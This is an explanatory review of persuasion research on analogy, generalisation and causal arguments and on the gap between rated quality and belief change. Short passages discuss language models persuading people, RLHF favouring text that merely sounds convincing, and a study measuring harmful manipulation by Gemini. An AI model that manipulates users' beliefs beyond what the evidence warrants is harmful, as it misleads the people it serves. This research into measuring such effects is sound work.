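# Which forms of argument change beliefs in AI-generated text, and how this differs from how good the arguments seem

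## Argument forms, rated quality and change of belief

An argument form is a pattern of reasoning that links evidence to a claim. To argue for an airport, a minister can point to a country that prospered after building one, cite figures for many such countries, or explain how the airport would create jobs. Persuasion researchers compare such forms by giving people different versions of a text and measuring what they believe afterwards. Some also ask people how good the arguments seemed, and these ratings do not always match the changes in belief. The same questions now apply to language models, which are computer programs that write and converse in ordinary language and can argue for a position on request.

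### One claim, three forms

Arguments about policy mostly appeal to consequences. *The good, the bad and the persuasive* (Sorm, 2010) gives the usual scheme: action A leads to B; B is desirable; therefore A is desirable. Either premise may need support. The first is a prediction, which arguments by analogy, generalisation or cause can support. For example, hardly anyone disputes that a stronger economy is desirable, so a debate about the economic case for a second airport is about whether the airport would strengthen the economy. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) cites earlier work by Areni and Lutz in which people had more trouble evaluating arguments about a consequence's probability than arguments about its desirability.

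Hoeken takes his definitions from a 1984 book by the argumentation scholars Rieke and Sillars. An argument by analogy supports a claim with one case that supposedly resembles the case at issue. In Hoeken's example, another country built a second airport and its economy grew strongly, so the same will happen in the Netherlands. The argument is only as good as the resemblance between the two countries' essential characteristics. A small trading nation with one crowded airport would be a decent comparison for the Netherlands, unlike a huge, thinly populated country.

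In an argument by generalisation, as Rieke and Sillars put it, "you look at a series of instances and from them claim a general principle". The minister might describe four or five countries that profited from a second airport or, with more cases, give the percentage that did. The number of cases matters, and so does how representative they are. A hundred cases normally support the claim better than two, but if most of the hundred are developing countries, they may be a poor basis for a prediction about the Netherlands.

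An argument by cause explains what would produce the predicted effect. For example, building and running the airport would employ thousands of people and strengthen the country's position in international distribution, which might attract foreign companies. This argument doesn't rely on comparisons with other countries. Its quality depends on whether it covers the important causes, including any that would work against the prediction. If a rival airport across the border took most of the new traffic, the minister could be right about how airports help economies but wrong about this one.

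Arguments by analogy typically use anecdotal evidence, generalisations use statistical evidence, and arguments from cause use causal evidence. These pairings don't always hold. For example, a generalisation can rest on a list of five countries without any statistics. Writers also differ in whether they name the argument form or the type of evidence. *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments* (1998), an earlier conference version of Hoeken's 2001 article, uses argument forms to label the same texts that the article labels by type of evidence.

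These findings don't give a fixed ranking of argument forms. According to Hoeken, a generalisation from a large, representative sample should convince more than an analogy, especially an analogy with a very different case. Whether a causal argument should convince more than a generalisation depends on how many of the important causes it identifies. So the claim that generalisation is stronger than analogy compares good examples of each. A minister with a bad sample and one nearly identical neighbour would do better to argue by analogy with the neighbour.

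Ordinary readers apply much the same standards when asked to judge arguments. In *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 108 people with no training in argumentation, who imagined they were applying to be a minister's speechwriter. Participants tried to write a strong and a weak argument of one form, ranked several others of the same form, and explained their choices. With analogies, 20 of 21 people weighed the relevant similarities between the cases. With causal arguments, 19 of 20 considered whether the cause was sufficient to produce the effect. People's criteria matched the standards less closely for arguments from example, the form in the study most like generalisation. Of 20 people, 17 checked whether an example was relevant to the claim, nine considered how many examples there were, and only three mentioned how typical they were. The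 low counts are weak evidence that people didn't know these criteria, because someone who had already found one reason to rank an argument last didn't need to give another.

### What "strong" can mean

A strong argument can mean one that supports its claim well, one that readers think supports its claim well, or one that changes readers' minds. An argument can have any of these properties without the others.

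Normative quality is how well an argument supports its claim by the standards of argumentation theory. An analogy between two very different countries has low normative quality even if every reader admires it. Perceived quality is how strong, sound or convincing readers say an argument is, usually on a rating scale. Actual persuasiveness is how much the message changes belief. Asking people how far a message changed their minds is an unreliable way to measure this. Hoeken cites a 1998 study by Wilson, Houston and Meyers in which people sometimes underestimated how much their own opinion had changed. His own experiment, the first to compare all three forms directly, therefore used separate scales for how probable the claim seemed and how good the argument seemed.

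Persuasion research had often failed to distinguish these properties. Its most influential theory, Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, predicts that people who think carefully about a message will be persuaded by strong arguments and resist weak ones. Sorm describes how researchers selected arguments to test this prediction. They wrote arguments they thought were strong or weak, had a group of people rate their persuasiveness, and kept the ones whose ratings matched their own intuition. Another group then read messages built from those arguments and recorded their thoughts. A message counted as strong if the thoughts were mostly favourable.

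After that procedure, a "strong" message is almost certain to persuade careful readers. If it didn't, the researchers would conclude that they had chosen the arguments badly or that the readers had not been careful, so neither result would count against the theory. The procedure also doesn't explain what made the arguments strong. Following a proposal by the persuasion scholar O'Keefe, Sorm instead takes the standard of quality from argumentation theory, independently of any observed effect, and then tests whether better arguments persuade more. They often do. Schellens and colleagues report that, in their group's experiments, people were less likely to accept a claim when the argument broke a criterion such as similarity for analogies, number of examples for generalisations, or sufficiency for causes. A few other criteria, such as the expertise of a quoted authority, did not always have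 the predicted effect.

### Measuring a change of belief

To measure a message's effect on someone, a researcher would need to know what that person would have believed without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect across a group by randomly assigning people to read different texts. With enough people, the groups start out similar on average, in their opinions as well as in traits such as age and education, so a later difference in average belief reflects the texts, apart from some chance variation. A control group, which receives no persuasive message or a neutral or weaker substitute, provides the baseline.

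Large AI experiments often record belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and report effects as points on that scale, which they call percentage points. If the control group averages 50 and the readers of a message average 60, the message has an effect of 10 percentage points. A message with a 10-point effect is 2 points more persuasive than one with an 8-point effect, which is also 25 per cent more persuasive, and headlines tend to use the larger number.

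The size of an effect also depends on what the control group does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had talked with a persuasive language model with people who had no persuasive conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group information cards that favoured one of two options. Its effects show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so a 5-point effect in that study would not mean the same as a 5-point effect in Hackenburg's.

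Random assignment makes the groups of readers similar, but the texts may still differ in more than argument form. If the generalisation about airports comes from a statistics office and the analogy comes from the minister, a difference in belief may be due to the source. An experiment on form has to keep the claim, length, source and liveliness of the writing as similar as possible across the texts.

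Two quantities then allow a comparison between ratings and belief. For two forms A and B:

ΔQ = mean quality rating of A − mean quality rating of B

ΔB = mean belief after reading A − mean belief after reading B

Calculating ΔB doesn't require a control group, because the control group's average cancels out: (A − control) − (B − control) = A − B. A control group is still useful for distinguishing two equally persuasive forms from two that have no effect, since ΔB is zero in both cases.

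A form moves belief beyond its perceived quality when ΔB has the opposite sign to ΔQ or is out of proportion to it. Suppose readers rate the airport analogy at 4 out of 7 and the generalisation at 5, yet belief in the claim averages 61 after the analogy and 55 after the generalisation. With the analogy as A, ΔQ is −1 and ΔB is +6, so the analogy moved belief more despite its lower rating. Something similar can happen with behaviour. Hoeken cites a study of census questionnaires in which people expected an appeal to the benefits of taking part to raise completion rates more than a reminder that it was mandatory, but the reminder worked better.

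A mismatch in size is harder to establish. Quality ratings and beliefs are often measured on different scales, so a one-point ΔQ doesn't correspond to any particular ΔB. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of its scale (the typical spread of people's answers) makes the units comparable, but doesn't show how much belief should change for a given gain in rated quality. Judging that requires a comparison with other messages. If a one-point advantage in ratings usually goes with a 3-point difference in belief, then a 12-point difference between two forms with the same ratings gap is unusually large.

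The cases are clearest when one of the two differences is close to zero. Hoeken describes work by Collins and colleagues in which readers rated colourful language as more persuasive, but it produced no significant change in attitude. ΔQ was therefore positive and ΔB was roughly zero.

Rated quality and change of belief can differ without any trickery. Readers may rate a sound generalisation too low and still be persuaded by it, in which case their beliefs followed the evidence better than their ratings did. Distinguishing this from a text that persuades by its form alone requires assessing the argument's normative quality, which neither ΔQ nor ΔB measures.

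### Language models, prompts and ratings

A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine it for use. People then steer it with a prompt, a written instruction that can set the topic, the side to argue and the manner of arguing.

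Researchers can randomise how a model persuades by varying its prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue for a given position on a British political issue and gave the model one of eight prompts at random. In one prompt, they told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, in another to tell stories, and in a third to draw out the participant's views before arguing. In a fourth, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

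Such a prompt sets a persuasion strategy, which is broader than an argument form. On the airport question, a model following the facts-and-evidence prompt might combine a generalisation (the share of countries that profited), an analogy (a description of the best-known of them) and a causal argument (how airports attract companies) in one reply. A story about one town near a new airport can serve as an analogy and also contain a causal argument. The model also writes a new text for each participant, so the experimenters control the instruction but not the wording, whereas an experiment on printed texts can hold everything except the form nearly constant. Finding that the facts prompt is more persuasive than the storytelling prompt therefore does not show that generalisation is more persuasive than analogy.

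The gap between ratings and belief change matters for AI text partly because of how developers train models. One common post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that fit human preferences and penalises those that do not. A preference between two replies is closer to a measure of their perceived quality than of their actual persuasiveness. If the people giving feedback favour text that sounds convincing, training will push a model to produce it, even if nobody has measured its effect on beliefs. Developers can also use other signals, such as whether answers in mathematics and code pass a check. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, then had it pick the most promising of at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn.

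Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, observe that much of the literature on persuasion by language models concerns people's perceptions of it. Part of their own study does too. They took posts from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people state an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it, and had three older models write counter-arguments. Paid online workers compared these with human replies that had earned such credit, and in 83 per cent of cases judged the machine-written argument more likely to change the poster's view. But the posters had written before 2016 and never saw the machine's replies, so only the human replies had a record of changing someone's mind. Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can substitute for measuring belief.

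Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in experiments with 10,101 participants, and separately measured whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, so checking a text for manipulative techniques is also not a reliable substitute for measuring its effect.

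## The first three-way comparison of analogy, generalisation and cause

In the 1980s, many persuasion researchers believed that one striking case would change more minds than statistics. Hoeken cites two reviews, from 1982 and 1990, that reached this conclusion. Marketers similarly believed that a message persuades better if it is vivid (colourful and easy to picture). According to *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, some experiments supported the marketers' belief, but in others vividness made no difference or made the message less persuasive.

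On a simple count of experiments, anecdotes looked more persuasive than statistics. Hoeken reports that *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (Baesler and Burgoon, 1994) found 19 experiments that directly compared the two. Anecdotes were more persuasive in 13, statistics in two, and neither in the other four. If both kinds of evidence were equally persuasive, the 15 decisive experiments would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time. O'Keefe concluded from such reviews that people were convinced by the analogy, although the generalisation was the argument that ought to convince them.

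That conclusion treats every anecdote as an analogy. *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse* points out that most of the research comparing anecdotes with statistics used them to support general claims. One family business that profited from foreign investors is a very small sample if the claim is about family businesses in general, and it becomes an analogy only if the claim is about another particular business. So few of the 13 wins for anecdotal evidence directly tested argument by analogy.

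### Separating the anecdote from its vividness

Baesler and Burgoon had a different objection, which was that the experiments had often compared a vivid text with a dull one as well as one case with many. Unlike a percentage, an anecdote usually has people and events that a reader can picture. Repeating such an experiment 13 times doesn't remove this flaw, which can produce the same result each time.

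They separated the two by writing four messages: a vivid story, a plain story, vivid statistics and plain statistics. Each participant read one message and reported their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. This time statistics were more persuasive than stories. Compared with a control group, both statistical messages still had an effect after 48 hours, and the vivid one still did after a week. Neither story had a detectable effect at either delay. Hoeken and Van Wijk found a similar advantage for statistics in 1997, with a message on a different topic.

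Vividness may well explain why anecdotes were more persuasive in older experiments, but it doesn't always help. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages as if participants had come across them incidentally, so nothing obliged participants to pay attention. The vivid messages were less memorable and less persuasive than the plain ones. The vividness explanation therefore works only if readers in the older experiments were paying enough attention to benefit from the vivid details.

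Statistics don't always persuade more than stories when the two are equally vivid. Baesler (1997), in *Persuasive Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence*, gave 100 students either three stories or three statistical messages, on crime, internships and birth control. Participants rated the two kinds of message as equally vivid and their sources as equally credible. On crime, agreement rose from 4.61 to 6.99 on a nine-point scale after the story and from 4.58 to 7.44 after the statistics. On internships, agreement barely changed. On birth control, it rose slightly after the statistics, from 3.76 to 4.05, but fell after the story, from 3.74 to 2.58.

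Baesler found no overall winner. But with only three topics, his test could have detected only a very large overall difference, so the result is weak evidence that stories and statistics work equally well. The variation between topics is better established. Baesler had expected statistics to do better because most people can remember a story that contradicts the one they are given, but few can produce figures that contradict a statistic. Yet participants listed about as many unfavourable thoughts after the statistics as after the stories.

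### Explanations and the transmission of AIDS

Causal evidence had received much less attention. Hoeken knew of only one experiment, by Slusher and Anderson in 1996, that compared it directly with statistical evidence. They tried to correct the belief that AIDS spreads through casual contact or mosquitoes. Some participants read causal evidence, for example that the virus is not concentrated in saliva, is absent from sweat and must be present in high concentration to infect anyone. Others read statistical evidence, such as a study that found no infections among more than 100 people who had lived normally with a family member without knowing that he or she had AIDS.

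The causal evidence changed false beliefs more than the statistics alone did. Tobin and Weary (2008), in *The Effects of Causal Uncertainty, Causal Importance, and Initial Attitude on Attention*, add that this was true whether participants read the explanation alone or with the statistics.

Slusher and Anderson's explanation builds on *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance* (Anderson, New and Speer, 1985), which suggested that a belief may depend on how many causal arguments a person can think of for and against it. Someone who thinks mosquitoes spread AIDS may already have the explanation that mosquitoes carry blood from one person to another. A fact about the concentration of the virus gives that person a competing explanation, whereas a count of infections leaves the old one in place. *Persuasion by Causal Arguments* (Tobin and Raymundo, 2009) also reports that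 people in Slusher and Anderson's experiment whose initial beliefs conflicted with the message discounted the statistics but not the causal evidence.

Preferring the explanation here was not necessarily a mistake. If nobody in a sample of 100 catches a disease, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is far from showing that casual contact is safe. The family study also covers only household contact, while the explanation applies to any contact involving saliva or sweat.

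From these results, Hoeken tentatively ranked causal evidence first, then statistical, then anecdotal. But the two halves of the ranking came from studies with different topics and texts.

### The cultural centre in Doetinchem

Hoeken's experiment compared arguments from analogy, generalisation and cause. The 1998 conference paper, *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments*, and the 2001 article describe the same 324 participants and report the same test results, so they count as one piece of evidence.

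Participants, aged 17 to 72, read an invented newspaper article about a council meeting in the Dutch town of Doetinchem. The mayor wanted to build a cultural centre. Some council members doubted it would be profitable and feared residents would have to cover the losses. The mayor answered that it would attract enough visitors and make a profit within four years. The article then gave one of three arguments for this claim, each six sentences and 75 words long.

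The argument by analogy was that a similar centre in Groningen had made a profit within four years. Hoeken deliberately made this a poor analogy. Groningen is much larger than Doetinchem, has a university and lies in a different part of the country, and his earlier work with Van Wijk had identified size, type of city and location as the features that most define a town. The argument by generalisation cited a study by the Dutch Organization of Municipalities of 27 centres in towns of various sizes across the country. On average, the centres had made a profit within four years. The argument by cause gave three reasons to expect visitors: people from nearby towns were already travelling to a faraway centre for films and plays, a popular cinema in a neighbouring town had burnt down, and Doetinchem had a growing number of well-educated, well-off residents, who tend to like such places.

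Each participant read one version, then answered four questions about how likely the centre was to make a profit within four years. They then answered five questions about the argument's quality, including how sound, strong and relevant it was. All the scales ran from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets, and the correlation between acceptance and rated quality within each group.

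| | Anecdotal | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 3.60 (1.15) | 3.57 (1.17) | 3.70 (1.22) |
| Acceptance of the claim | 3.67 (1.34) | 4.17 (1.40) | 3.62 (1.38) |
| Rated quality | 3.00 (1.30) | 3.95 (1.27) | 3.91 (1.23) |
| Correlation of acceptance and quality | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The three texts seemed about equally vivid, so vividness can't explain the other differences. The statistical evidence was more persuasive than the anecdotal, as Baesler and Burgoon had found. Hoeken expected the causal evidence to be the most persuasive, but it was no more persuasive than the anecdotal evidence, an analogy that he had deliberately weakened. Readers still rated the quality of the causal evidence almost as highly as that of the statistics and far above that of the analogy. The form of the argument accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in quality ratings but only 3 per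 cent of the variation in acceptance.

The experiment had no control group and did not measure participants' beliefs beforehand, so it is impossible to tell how much any of the texts changed belief. The averages of 3.67 and 3.62 are slightly below the midpoint of the scale. They could mean that the analogy and the causal argument slightly persuaded sceptical readers, had no effect, or backfired as Baesler's birth-control story did.

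### The mismatch in standard deviations

Putting ΔQ and ΔB in standard deviations means dividing each difference in means by a pooled standard deviation for the two texts. As the groups are almost the same size, that is roughly the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. For the rated quality of the causal and anecdotal texts:

pooled standard deviation = √((1.23² + 1.30²) / 2) ≈ 1.27

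ΔQ = (3.91 − 3.00) / 1.27 ≈ 0.72

For acceptance of the claim:

pooled standard deviation = √((1.38² + 1.34²) / 2) ≈ 1.36

ΔB = (3.62 − 3.67) / 1.36 ≈ −0.04

The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

| Comparison | ΔQ (rated quality) | ΔB (acceptance) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical minus anecdotal | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Causal minus anecdotal | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Causal minus statistical | −0.03 | −0.40 |

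Each group had a little over 100 people, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.27. The causal text was rated higher in quality than the anecdotal text and was accepted less than the statistical text, and both differences are well outside that margin. It was also accepted slightly less than the anecdotal text, but that difference is well within the margin.

The statistical text beat the anecdotal text by 0.74 in quality and by 0.36 in acceptance, or about half as much. At the same rate, the causal text's advantage of 0.72 in quality over the anecdotal text should have come with an advantage of about 0.35 in acceptance, but it came with none. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single pair of texts. The comparison between the causal and statistical texts doesn't depend on that rate. Readers thought the two arguments were about equally good but found the claim more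 probable after reading the statistical one.

The correlations describe individuals, whereas ΔQ and ΔB compare group averages. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 44 per cent for the anecdotal text, 34 per cent for the statistical and 14 per cent for the causal. So people who admired the causal argument were only a little more likely than others to accept its conclusion. The difference between the causal and anecdotal correlations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the causal and statistical correlations is less certain.

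But a high correlation doesn't show that an argument persuaded anyone. A reader who already expected the centre to make money might have rated any argument for it generously. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which how well an argument fit people's beliefs had about three times the effect of its quality. Hoeken could not check for this without knowing his participants' earlier opinions.

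### Why the causal argument might have fallen short

Hoeken considers several explanations for the different results and presents the source of the causal argument as the likely one. In Slusher and Anderson's experiment, the explanation of how AIDS spreads appeared to come from scientific research. In Doetinchem, the causal argument came from the mayor, who had proposed the centre and was no expert on running one. Hoeken predicts that a causal argument from an independent expert would beat a generalisation.

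By 2001 Hoeken had objected that if readers distrusted the mayor, they should also have rated the causal argument below the statistics, which they didn't. But a reader can find an argument sound and still doubt the facts in it, such as how many local people travel to a distant cultural centre. Distrust of the mayor also fits the acceptance scores better than Hoeken notes. According to the wording of one quality question, the Groningen example came from the mayor too. The two texts that relied on him therefore scored 3.67 and 3.62, while the one with an independent source scored 4.17. The analogy's lower rating could then simply reflect its poor quality.

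Later experiments by Tobin and her colleagues held the source constant. Tobin and Weary had 299 students read an editorial against legalising casinos in Ohio, always attributed to the same social scientist. To support the claim that casinos attract poorer people, one version explained that gambling offers them a chance to get rich. Another stated that about 78 per cent of slot-machine players have low incomes. Tobin and Weary report no overall difference in persuasion between causal and statistical arguments. Readers in a small pilot study also rated neither kind as stronger. This fits the idea that the mayor, not the causal form, made the Doetinchem argument less persuasive, but it doesn't support Hoeken's prediction that an expert's explanation would be more persuasive.

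Tobin and Raymundo also varied the source. Their message argued against a longer spring break at American universities, and its author was either a social scientist or a dental technician. Before reading it, some participants did a word puzzle meant to make them more confident that other people understand causes. Among those who did the puzzle and read the social scientist's message, strong causal arguments produced an average score of 5.89 out of 7, compared with 4.22 for strong statistical ones. Weak causal arguments scored 3.71, below the 4.11 for weak statistical ones. An expert may therefore help a good causal argument, at least for readers who trust the expert's grasp of causes. However, each of these groups had only about 11 people, and the "strong" arguments were those that predicted worse consequences, such as lower grades instead of less time for email.

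Another explanation is the order of the questions. Participants said how probable a profit was before they rated the argument. Hoeken suggests that a causal argument needs closer inspection, and that readers noticed how sound it was only when they were asked to rate it, after they had given their opinion of the claim. He adds that people can't have been reading carelessly throughout, because the statistics were more persuasive than the analogy even before anyone was asked about quality.

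The obvious test of Hoeken's explanation is to ask about argument quality before asking about acceptance. If he is right, acceptance of the claim should then rise for the causal text. PsyPost describes a second experiment in which half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs and the other half did the reverse. The order had no apparent effect on the ratings, which is mildly reassuring about the 3.91 in Hoeken's table. But his explanation depends on whether thinking about an argument's quality makes people believe its conclusion more, and the ratings don't settle that.

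Finally, Hoeken suggests that people rate causal arguments highly because they believe such arguments are convincing, whether or not the arguments convince them. In 1988 Collins and colleagues explained the high ratings of colourful language in the same way, by a widespread belief that such language persuades. Hoeken argues that because people understand much of the world through cause and effect, a causal argument might also seem more convincing than it is.

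This explanation fits the lower ratings of anecdotal evidence better than the similar ratings of statistical and causal evidence. *Comparing the Actual and Expected Persuasiveness of Evidence Types* (Hornikx, 2008) asked Dutch and French participants which evidence would persuade other people. They put causal evidence above anecdotal, in line with the ratings in Doetinchem. But they put statistics first, well above causal evidence, whereas Hoeken's readers rated the two almost equally. If those readers had relied on a general belief about what persuades, they would have been expected to rate statistics higher.

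A simpler explanation, which Hoeken doesn't discuss, is that the acceptance and quality questions were mostly about different claims. The acceptance questions were about whether the centre would make a profit within four years, while four of the five quality questions were about the argument that it would attract enough visitors. The causal text gave three reasons to expect visitors but, as Hoeken describes it, said nothing about costs or how long a profit would take. The other two texts directly reported profits within four years. A reader could reasonably think the mayor had made a good case that the cultural centre would be busy and still doubt that it would make a profit by year four. If readers did think this, the mismatch between high quality ratings and low acceptance is weak evidence about causal arguments in general.

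The experiment used one topic and one text for each form, so it can't rule out any of these explanations. The causal argument was also the one with the burnt-down cinema, and a better set of reasons might have done as well as the statistics. The analogy was bad by design, so its poorer result doesn't show that generalisations work better than good analogies. A comparison with a town much like Doetinchem could have produced a different result. Hoeken warns against drawing general conclusions from a single message and asks for replications with other topics and other examples of each kind of evidence.

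## Later tests of the ranking of argument forms

*The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (Hoeken and Hustinx, 2002) repeated the comparison with 20 claims instead of one and added a fourth type, expert evidence, in which an authority vouches for the claim.

One claim was that relaxation rooms in offices sharply reduce sick leave in the Netherlands. The anecdote was about Thomas Kepers, who hadn't called in sick since he started using his office's relaxation room. The statistical evidence was a large study in which companies with such facilities had 24 per cent less absence. The causal evidence was that an hour's relaxation a day reduces stress, which makes employees healthier. The expert was a professor of leisure and organisation who simply repeated the claim.

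The participants were 160 rail passengers. Each rated the likelihood of all 20 claims on a five-point scale, reading four claims with each type of evidence and four with none. Hoeken and Hustinx used the ratings of claims without evidence as a baseline, which the Doetinchem experiment lacked.

Anecdotes raised belief less than the other three types of evidence did. Statistics raised it slightly more than causal and expert evidence, but the difference was so small that it could be chance. Causal evidence was clearly more effective than anecdotes, whereas the two had been about equal in the Doetinchem study. These results support only one part of Hoeken's original tentative ranking (causal, then statistical, then anecdotal), which is that anecdotes come last.

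The type of evidence accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in the ratings when Hoeken and Hustinx analysed them by participant, and more than two-thirds when they analysed each claim's average rating. They call the effect very large because of the second figure, but that exaggerates it, since averaging over 32 people removes most of the disagreement between individuals. The higher figure is better read as a sign that the effect was consistent across claims. Anecdotes did worse on most of the claims, so they would probably do worse on another 20 of the same kind.

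### One case, two kinds of claim

Anecdotes were weak evidence in that experiment because a single case like Kepers's had to support a general claim. Hoeken and Hustinx point out that his story would instead be an argument by analogy if the claim were about one of his colleagues.

They published three follow-up experiments in 2009. Statistics persuaded more than an anecdote when the claim was general. When the claim was about a particular case, an anecdote about a similar case was as persuasive as statistics, but an anecdote about a dissimilar case was less persuasive.

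This fits the Doetinchem result, where the claim was about one town and the anecdote came from a very different one. The rule that "statistics beat anecdotes" is therefore incomplete, because whether they do depends on the claim the anecdote has to support.

### French and Dutch readers

All these participants were Dutch. *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality* (Hornikx and Hoeken, 2007) compared the four types of evidence among 600 French and Dutch readers and found that the types' relative persuasiveness differed between the two countries. *Cultural Differences In The Persuasiveness Of Normatively Strong And Normatively Weak Expert Evidence* (Hornikx, 2006) gives the order from a 2005 article in Dutch, which probably describes the same experiment. For Dutch readers, expert evidence was about as persuasive as causal evidence, less persuasive than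 statistics and more persuasive than anecdotes. For French readers, it was as persuasive as statistics and more persuasive than both causal and anecdotal evidence.

Hornikx and Hoeken suspected that the French defer more to authority than the Dutch do. In his next experiment, Hornikx therefore measured authoritarian attitudes and preference for expert information. French and Dutch students scored about the same on both, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

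Hornikx (2008) compared how persuasive people expected these types of evidence to be with how persuasive they actually were, and concluded that people's expectations are generally accurate. The 174 participants ranked statistics first, expert evidence second, causal evidence third and anecdotes last. That is close to the actual Dutch order. The French participants' main error was to rank expert evidence below statistics.

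This makes it seem less likely that readers generally rate causal arguments highly without being especially persuaded by them, as they did with the one in Doetinchem. But ranking four broad types of argument is an easy test. Someone could know that statistics usually persuade people more than anecdotes do and still be unable to say which of two statistical arguments would change more minds.

### Good and bad versions of one form

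Ranking argument forms also means assuming that the form matters more than how well the writer uses it. Sorm tested the effect of how well an argument is made by writing strong and weak versions of the same argument. Each weak version failed at least one normative criterion of argument quality that the strong version met. About 187 visitors to a public library in Nijmegen rated their agreement with each conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7.

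One of Sorm's claims was that playing Mozart in home furnishing shops increases turnover. In the strong causal argument, the music improves customers' mood, which raises turnover. In the weak one, customers merely stay longer and listen. Sorm also classed an argument as causal if it gave a general rule without a mechanism, such as that furnishing shops usually benefit financially from playing classical music. The weak versions of this argument replaced classical music with popular music (the wrong cause) or the financial benefit with a promotional one (the wrong effect).

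| Flaw in the weak version | Agreement, strong | Agreement, weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cause not sufficient for the effect | 4.33 | 3.97 |
| General rule about a different cause | 4.01 | 3.42 |
| General rule about a different effect | 4.01 | 3.65 |
| Authority with a stake in the claim | 4.43 | 4.17 |
| Two untypical examples instead of two typical ones | 3.96 | 3.70 |

Every flaw in the table lowered agreement, although the result for examples is borderline. The wrong cause lowered it most, by a little under half a standard deviation, and the other flaws lowered it by between about a fifth and a quarter. Two examples were also more persuasive than one. But each type of argument had its own set of claims, so the table can't show whether arguments from authority persuade people more than arguments from cause. It also doesn't show whether the weak versions persuaded anyone. Sorm had 40 other people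 rate the claims without arguments beforehand, but she used their ratings to choose claims that were neither widely accepted nor widely rejected, not as a baseline for measuring persuasion.

Some flaws made no reliable difference to belief. Readers were about as willing to believe a student as someone with a doctorate, and an expert in the wrong field as one in the right field. Sorm suggests that readers without a strong opinion may have felt unqualified to reject even a poor expert.

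In a smaller study of 100 people, Sorm asked half of them how well each argument supported its conclusion and the other half how far they agreed with the conclusion. Strong versions of the arguments scored higher on both questions, by similar amounts. For causal arguments, flaws seemed to lower ratings of support more than agreement, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sorm's explanation is that a reader who finds an argument bad can still accept the conclusion for other reasons. She decided that measuring agreement alone would be enough for the main experiment, but two groups of 50 are limited evidence for that decision.

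Hornikx's 2006 experiment is a clearer case of readers seeing a flaw without being affected by it. He gave 300 Dutch and 300 French students claims with strong or weak support. The strong statistics were figures such as 78 per cent of 314 people, and the weak ones were figures such as 35 per cent of 46. The strong experts worked in a relevant field and the weak ones didn't. (The second study in Hornikx and Hoeken's 2007 article has the same design, number of participants and result, so the two are probably one experiment.)

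The strong versions persuaded the Dutch students more than the weak ones did, but there was no detectable difference for the French students. The French students still noticed the difference in quality. When Hornikx asked about the experts' competence, they rated the relevant experts 3.02 out of 5 and the irrelevant ones 2.61. The Dutch gap was wider, at 3.30 against 2.33. So for the French students ΔQ was positive and ΔB was about zero, with the form held constant. The Dutch result for statistics is harder to interpret because the weak version had both a smaller sample and a much lower percentage, and the students may have responded only to the percentage.

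The Dutch students also cared about an expert's field, unlike Sorm's library visitors. Sorm suggests that university students are more used to ranking experts by their credentials.

### Flawed analogies in longer texts

*Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse* lists two experiments on analogies, the third of the 2009 set and another from 2012, in which a similar case persuaded more than a dissimilar one. Both used short fragments with little more than a claim and its evidence. In a 2007 experiment, Hoeken and Hustinx found the same effect in short fragments, but it disappeared when they added information unrelated to the argument.

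An earlier study by Hoeken, which Hoeken and Hustinx describe, had suggested this. He asked people whether extra streetlights would reduce burglaries in the town of Haaksbergen. Each person read that burglaries had fallen by 42 per cent, either in a similar town, in a dissimilar town, or on average across 48 towns. Readers rated the dissimilar town as less relevant, but all three texts were equally persuasive. Readers may have noticed the 42 per cent and overlooked how many towns it came from.

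Perhaps none of these readers cared enough about the topic to check the comparison. Hornikx therefore used a proposal that would affect his participants directly. In *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence*, 286 residents of Nijmegen and Arnhem read what looked like a letter from their own council about more expensive litter bags or a deposit on drink bottles. The letter said the measure had worked in another city. For Nijmegen, that city was either Tilburg, which also has an old centre and many students, or Wassenaar, which residents consider very different.

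Reading about a similar city did not change beliefs or attitudes detectably more than reading about a dissimilar one. Among those who would vote, 66.7 per cent supported the measure after reading about a similar city and 57.9 per cent after reading about a dissimilar one. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. In half of the letters, Hornikx added that the measure had worked in 14 towns, which made no clear difference either.

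He then asked the people who had read about the 14 towns what they thought of the council's choice of example. Of those who answered, 73 per cent approved of the similar city and 28 per cent of the dissimilar one. They could recognise a bad analogy when asked about it, but the quality of the analogy doesn't seem to have mattered much while they were reading the letter.

### Averages of statistics against stories

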